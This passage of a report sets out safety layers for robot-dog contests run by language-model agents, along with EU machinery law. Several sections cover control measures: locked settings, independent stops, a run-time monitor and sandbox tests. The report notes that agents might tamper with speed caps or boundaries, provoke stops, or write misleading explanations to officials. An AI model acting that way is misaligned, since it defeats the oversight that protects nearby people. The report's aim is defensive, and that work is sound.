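| 0.5 m/s | 1.9 J | 0.2 m | 0.7 m | 75% | 1.3 m |
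| 1 m/s | 7.5 J | 0.55 m | 1.0 m | 64% | 2.0 m |
| 2 m/s | 30 J | 1.6 m | 2.05 m | 35% | 4.1 m |
| 3 m/s | 68 J | 3.15 m | 3.6 m | 8% | 7.2 m |

A speed cap of 1 m/s is a reasonable compromise. At 2 m/s the dogs could use only about a third of the floor, and at 3 m/s a contest would hardly be possible.

Two dogs reaching for the same ball would be much less than 2 metres apart. The organisers' software could therefore give right of way to whichever dog first comes within 2 metres of the ball, and stop the other. A dog that starts braking 2 metres from the ball stops about 1.45 metres from it, which leaves its rival room to pick up the ball. If the rival hasn't picked it up after 30 seconds, it has to back away and the other dog gets a turn. This breaks a deadlock without relaxing any safety limit, unlike the recovery modes of the 2007 Urban Challenge.

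A shorter heartbeat timeout causes more false stops, while a longer one lets the dog travel further before it stops. Suppose the organisers' transmitter sends 20 messages a second and the radio loses 1% of them at random. A dog that stopped after two missing messages in a row would make a false stop in nearly half of all five-minute matches. If it stopped after four, it would do so in about one match in 17,000. Waiting for four takes 0.2 seconds and, at 1 m/s, adds only 10 centimetres of travel compared with waiting for two, so 0.2 seconds is the better timeout. The remaining 0.1 seconds of the assumed delay is for the dog's computer to respond. Real interference tends to destroy several messages in a row, so false stops would probably be more common than calculated here.

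All four choices depend on assumed inputs. When a Siemens team interrupted communications with a walking humanoid, the robot took up to 1.3 seconds to stop. A robot dog that kept walking at 1 m/s for that long would hit the wall. The organisers need to measure their own dogs' stopping distances on the arena floor, including with a low battery, and use the longest.

### Seven layers

The layers run from the wall, which needs no software, to the rules, which work only through people's incentives:

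| Layer | Failure it covers | What it depends on | Who controls it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall and locked gate | All the electronics fail | Strength, height, a closed gate | Venue staff | Incidents: Thruxton, Beijing |
| Speed and force limits | The software requests too much | Walking controller and motor drives | Organisers | Force: Moscow chess robot. Speed: inference |
| Independent stop | The agent, monitor or radio fails | Heartbeat receiver and power relay | Organisers | Incident: XAV-250 |
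| Geofence | A dog heads for the wall | Overhead cameras | Organisers | Incident: Caltech's van Alice |
| Run-time monitor | A command is invalid or leads to a collision | A correct map and braking model | Organisers | Incidents: Thruxton, Project Fetch |
| Human supervisor | A hazard that no sensor covers | A clear view and attention | Organisers' officials | Incidents: Urban Challenge, Tempe |
| Contest rules | A team or agent gains by weakening a safeguard | Logs, and penalties that outweigh the gain | Contest director | Mostly inference |

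The arena wall has to stop a robot dog whose speed cap has failed. If the motors can drive the dog at 3 m/s and the wall gives by 2 centimetres, the average force is about 3,400 newtons, nine times the force at 1 m/s. Some robot dogs can do backflips, so the arena also needs a high wall or a net roof.

The gate needs a lock as well as a switch. A dog takes 0.8 seconds to stop, long enough for a person walking at 1.6 m/s to cover 1.3 metres, and the dog's nose may be only 0.65 metres from the gate. The lock should therefore stay closed until both dogs are lying down without power. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, requires such a lock wherever someone could reach a moving machine before the danger has ended. The agents must have no connection to the lock, because a program that opened the gate would remove the only layer of protection that works without electronics.

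**Speed and force limits.** A simple device can limit the speed of a wheeled robot's axle, but a legged robot has no axle. Hardware can limit the current to each leg motor, and therefore the force, but the limit on walking speed has to be in the robot dog's low-level walking controller, which accepts requests for speed and direction. The organisers should lock the controller's settings before the match. An agent has an obvious reason to change them, because doubling its speed cap would let it reach the ball in half the time.

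**Independent stop.** A 15 kg robot dog that loses power while standing can drop 30 centimetres, releasing 44 joules, about six times its energy at walking speed. The stop should therefore make the dog halt and lie down before a relay cuts the power. If the dog is still up after three seconds, a separate timer cuts the power anyway. The pause on the XAV-250 truck failed because it used the truck's normal brakes, so the relay and timer must not depend on the dog's computer.

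Both dogs should receive their heartbeat signal from the same transmitter, so that both stop if it fails. The agent's computer must not generate this signal, because a leftover process could keep sending it after the agent's main program has crashed.

The geofence should use positions from the organisers' cameras, because Alice's own estimate showed it in the right place while it was driving at a concrete barrier. If the cameras lose track of either robot dog, both should stop. Agents should not have access to the boundary file, because they could move the limit, even by accident while correcting their own maps.

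A **run-time monitor** on the organisers' computer checks every command. It accepts a speed only if it is a number between the minimum and maximum, which excludes "not a number", and it rejects any path that comes too close to the wall or the other dog. It also makes each movement command expire after half a second unless the agent's program renews it. An instruction to walk for five seconds, as in Project Fetch, would move the dog only half a metre before the monitor checked again. The agent should receive the reason for a rejection but not be able to edit the check.

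**Human supervisor.** Two officials each hold a spring-loaded switch, and if either lets go, both robot dogs stop. If an official takes 1.5 seconds to react, a dog travels 1.75 metres before it stops. This is too slow to prevent the dogs from colliding, but fast enough to respond to a smoking battery or a child climbing the wall. The officials should watch the arena and receive no messages from the agents, because a language model can write a convincing explanation of why nothing is wrong even when something is.

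Agents should be kept away from all these controls because language models have broken safety rules in simulated tasks without being asked to. Nobody has measured how often an agent would tamper with a robot's limits, but locking the settings is an easy precaution.

### Rules for teams and agents

**Fault tests before admission.** The organisers should deliberately cause faults and check that the dog stops. They could jam the radio, freeze the agent's program, send an invalid speed, shift the reported position by a metre and block the path with a dummy. A few successful stops are weak evidence, but if a dog stops correctly 60 times in a row, the organisers can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one stop in 20. Testing each of the five faults 60 times, at one test a minute, takes five hours per dog. The team has to repeat the tests after any change to the legs, battery or walking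 controller.

**A team should not lose points for a justified stop.** The clock should stop, and the dogs should resume from where they lay down. If the organisers restarted the match from the corners, a team with a 10% chance of winning could raise it to 50% by provoking a stop. A stop should count as justified if the log shows that a real fault, a blocked path or an official triggered it. This should include stops that an official calls by reasonable mistake, because officials will otherwise hesitate to call them.

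An agent could still cause stops by repeatedly walking at its rival. The organisers could give it one warning and then award the match to the other team. This penalty applies only to dangerous commands, so a team loses nothing when a sensor fails.

A team should be removed from the whole event if its agent disables a safeguard or tries to. Blocked attempts should count because whether they succeed depends on the organisers' defences, not on the agent. Removal should cover the whole event because losing a single match hardly deters a team that is already behind. The penalty should not depend on intent, which is hard to establish for a person and harder for a language model. The threat of removal may have no effect on the agent itself, but it influences the team, which chooses the model, writes its instructions and can test it beforehand.

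**True information about the setting.** The agents' instructions should state that the dogs are real and that people are nearby. In Anthropic's 2026 cybersecurity incidents, the instructions wrongly described real systems as a simulation.

**Logs and reports.** The organisers should keep every command and rejection, the dogs' positions, the agents' text and code, and video on a computer that neither team can write to. They should publish a report on each injury, collision and near miss, following the Munich team's six steps but with an outside investigator and the raw logs. They also need to define a near miss before the first match, for example as two dogs coming within 30 centimetres of each other at more than 0.3 m/s. Without a definition, a year with few reported near misses might only mean that they went unrecorded.

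### Agents that write code during a match

An admission test applies only to the program tested. A model can write a robot's control program in minutes, as in the second Project Fetch experiment, so an agent could replace its controller between attempts at the ball. The fault tests remain valid only if the new code cannot affect anything they covered. The X-62A team relied on the same principle for its frequent software changes.

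The agent's code should run on its own computer, with a single cable to the monitor and no internet connection. Before the event, the organisers should run a hostile program on that computer that tries to raise the speed cap, move the boundary, imitate the heartbeat and reach the internet. All four attempts should fail. Without this test, a configuration error like the one in Anthropic's incidents could go unnoticed.

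New code can also contain ordinary bugs. The monitor could limit a dog to 0.3 m/s for the first ten seconds after each rewrite, which cuts its stopping distance from 55 to 11 centimetres. Agents would lose about seven metres of progress each time. That loss might discourage useful corrections, so the organisers could stop the match clock for a fixed number of rewrites.

### What approving each command can catch

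A person who approves each command can catch a wrong destination, a plan that makes no sense or a distance far longer than the room. If someone had seen the Project Fetch dog's planned path on a map of the room, the dog would probably not have moved.

Approval protects much less against anything that changes quickly. If the approver takes three seconds, the rival dog can move three metres and enter a path that was clear. The monitor therefore has to check the path again when the movement starts. Approval also cannot prevent a stumble, a slipping foot or a frozen program.

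The number of commands also makes human approval difficult. An agent that issues a command every two seconds produces 150 in a five-minute match. A person who takes three seconds to approve each one would need seven and a half minutes. People in a hurry will start to approve commands without reading them. If one command in 100 is dangerous and the approver misses 10% of those, about 15 dangerous commands get through in 100 matches.

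When an agent writes a program, one approval can cover thousands of commands. A program that renews its command 20 times a second sends 6,000 in a five-minute match, some from branches that run only in unusual situations. Approval therefore works best for rare, slow decisions, such as whether to load a new program or restart after a fault. The approver should work for the organisers, and both agents should wait the same fixed time. Otherwise, the team with the less careful approver will have an advantage.

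### The same calculation for a race car

For the DevBot 2.0, the table uses the 61 m/s it could reach at Monteblanco, the 13.5 m/s² braking limit from Modena and the same delays as for the dog:

| | Robot dog | Race car |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1 m/s | 61 m/s |
| Kinetic energy | 7.5 J | 2.2 million J |
| Distance during a 0.2-second heartbeat timeout | 0.2 m | 12 m |
| Stopping distance, automatic stop | 0.55 m | 156 m |
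| Stopping distance, person reacting in 1.5 s | 1.75 m | 229 m |
| Time to stop, automatic stop | 0.8 s | 4.8 s |

The geofence scales worst because a track is only a few car widths across, which leaves no room for a 156-metre margin. Suppose a car 5 metres from a wall veers towards it at an angle of 10 degrees. The car is 29 metres from the wall along that path and covers 18 of them before the brakes act, so it hits the wall at about 59 m/s, only 2 m/s slower than before braking.

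The wall works better than that figure suggests. At such a shallow angle, the car moves towards the wall at only 10 m/s, and that sideways movement carries about 60,000 joules, or 3% of the total. A smooth, strong wall close to the track can redirect the car, but a wall hit head-on has to absorb all the energy. Race organisers therefore depend on the shape of the barrier much more than the dogs' organisers do.

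A speed cap would work, but the cars would be too slow to race. To stop within 10 metres, the car could drive at no more than 46 km/h, close to the speed of Formula Student's braking test. A car at speed also has no equivalent of lying down without power, because once stationary it blocks the cars behind it.

A language model could not drive the car directly, because if it takes two seconds to reply, the car covers 122 metres in that time, compared with 2 metres for a walking dog. The model could choose a strategy, such as when to attempt a pass, and leave the driving to faster software. The input checks, the separate stop circuit, the logs and the rule on justified stops need little change.

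### What the EU Machinery Regulation requires

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and repeals the 2006 Machinery Directive that day, as a Northern Ireland Assembly document confirms. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* explains that a correction moved the date from 14 January.

The regulation defines autonomous mobile machinery as mobile machinery with a mode in which it performs all its essential safety functions without an operator's constant involvement. Such a machine must meet several requirements:

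- It must work in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices, or detect people, domestic animals and obstacles nearby. If the risk assessment calls for both, it must do both.
- Where relevant, it needs a function through which a remote supervisor receives information and alerts. The supervisor may only stop it, start it or move it to a safe position, and only while able to see its working area. If this function is off, the machine must not operate.
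- It must not act outside its defined task and movement space.
- Neither the machine nor its operators may change its settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, including while it is learning.
- A lost network connection or a steering failure must not make it dangerous.

The walled arena, the officials' limited controls and the locked settings in the worked contest fit these requirements well. Remote-controlled machines must also stop automatically when an expected signal does not arrive in time (a heartbeat rule). For machinery in general, an emergency stop must back up other safeguards, not replace them. The section that sets this emergency-stop requirement does not cover the travel of mobile machines, which has separate braking rules.

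The regulation is also a reason to use a simple monitor. If a safety function relies on machine learning and its behaviour can evolve, an outside body has to assess it. This requirement does not apply to fixed software that cannot learn.

Software-based safety systems in machines with evolving behaviour or varying autonomy must record data on their safety decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. The data is kept only to demonstrate compliance when a national authority makes a reasoned request. This rule gives no access to injured people or rival teams, so contest rules that require published logs would go further than the law.

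### The 2026 amendment

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, machinery will no longer be directly subject to most of the duties for high-risk systems in the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. Instead, the European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers may rely on standards written for the AI Act.

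In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) object that this leaves workers' protection uncertain for two years. They describe a forklift whose AI braking fails to recognise a colleague and leaves no record that would explain why. They also argue that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee.

The objection is partly right. The Machinery Regulation's own requirements, including the limits on movement and the recording of safety decisions, still apply from January 2027. The AI Act's high-risk rules for other products also start only in August 2028, so machinery is no further behind than those products. But the original timetable had all of the AI Act in force by August 2027, and the amount of protection workers get now depends on what the Commission writes.

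A second proposal would amend the regulation on digital documents and common technical specifications, but it does not appear to change what a machine must do. The Council of the European Union's *Omnibus IV* (2026) still listed the proposal as pending in June.

### Are contests and research machines exempt?

The regulation excludes motor vehicles "exclusively intended for competition", which should exempt a purpose-built driverless racing car, but it has no general exemption for contests. A robot dog is probably not a motor vehicle in this sense, and one sold for general use is not exclusively intended for competition.

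It also excludes machines specially designed and built for research, for temporary use in laboratories. A university's experimental robot dog could qualify in the laboratory, but the exemption fits poorly once the dog competes in front of an audience. If the university built the dog for its own use, it counts as the manufacturer and has the duties of one. Separate exclusions cover military machines and most aircraft, so many contest drones fall under other laws.

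Organisers might also turn to the rule for trade fairs, demonstrations and "similar events". It lets exhibitors display a machine that does not comply, if a visible sign states that it does not comply and will not be supplied until it does. Exhibitors must also protect people during demonstrations. It is unclear whether a contest counts as a similar event, and competing with a machine goes beyond displaying it.

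Code written during a match may count as a "substantial modification" of the machine. A digital change qualifies if the manufacturer did not foresee it, it creates or increases a danger, and the machine then needs new guards or certain other protection. A manufacturer that designs its robot dog to accept outside programs within fixed limits has foreseen such changes. If an agent breaks through those limits, the change could be substantial, and whoever is responsible for it may have to take on the manufacturer's duties.

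### Would strict limits make the contest pointless?

If every robot dog in a contest walks at 1 m/s, the organizers cannot learn which agent controls a fast robot best. They also miss failures that appear only at speed. The Munich car's planner, for example, worked at several tracks before its flaw appeared in a braking zone at Modena.

Speed is probably not what limits these agents. In the second Project Fetch experiment, the model's weakness was handling the ball. A slow contest would still test that skill, along with planning around a rival. It would also produce a count of the commands the monitor blocked, whereas in an unrestricted contest, a dangerous command that happens to hit nothing would not show up in the result.

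If the monitor steps in too often, the match mainly tests the monitor. The organisers should publish the share of time it overrode each agent, and treat a result as doubtful if that share is large. They could raise the speed cap in stages, as the X-62A team did with its manoeuvres, but each increase would need a bigger arena. At 2 m/s, an arena would have to be about 12 metres square to leave the same usable floor space.

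False stops are more dangerous for race cars than for robot dogs. If the leading dog halts instantly with its rival 2 metres behind, the gap between their bodies is 1.3 metres. The follower needs 0.25 metres to brake, so it can react up to 1.05 seconds later and still avoid contact. A race car following at 61 m/s with a 50-metre gap could not avoid a car that stopped instantly, however quickly it reacted. A stop should therefore slow all the cars together, keep their steering active and use full braking only when the alternative is worse.

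### How far racing lessons apply to roads

Officials can stop an errant racing car by radio, and Gan and Labi propose giving traffic control centres the same power on public roads. The idea has some merit, because California's only available response to Waymo's failures in construction zones was to bar the whole fleet from freeways. But a traffic centre could not slow the human drivers behind a stopped car, as race officials can slow every car on the track at once. A central stop system would also be an attractive target for hackers.

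Technical lessons about failures tend to transfer better. At Monza, bridges over the track blocked satellite signals, so teams had to rely more on maps and cameras, as a road car must in a tunnel. Gan and Labi point out that road courses resemble real roads more than ovals do, and that race cars are designed differently from production cars.

They also note that racing cars compete and may obstruct each other, while drivers on many roads give way as a courtesy. A planner that learned to win a corner could be too aggressive for a motorway junction. The Uber car in Tempe failed to predict the path of a woman pushing a bicycle, a situation that racing never tests.

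Gan and Labi are less convincing when they treat each accident-free race as evidence that autonomous systems are dependable. In the January 2025 race at Las Vegas, four cars each drove at most 20 laps of a 1.5-mile oval, or 120 miles in total. At 95% confidence, an accident-free race of that length can't rule out an average of one crash every 40 miles. It would take about 27,500 such races to show a rate as low as that of US drivers, who have one injury per 1.1 million miles, and the evidence would still come only from driving on a speedway.
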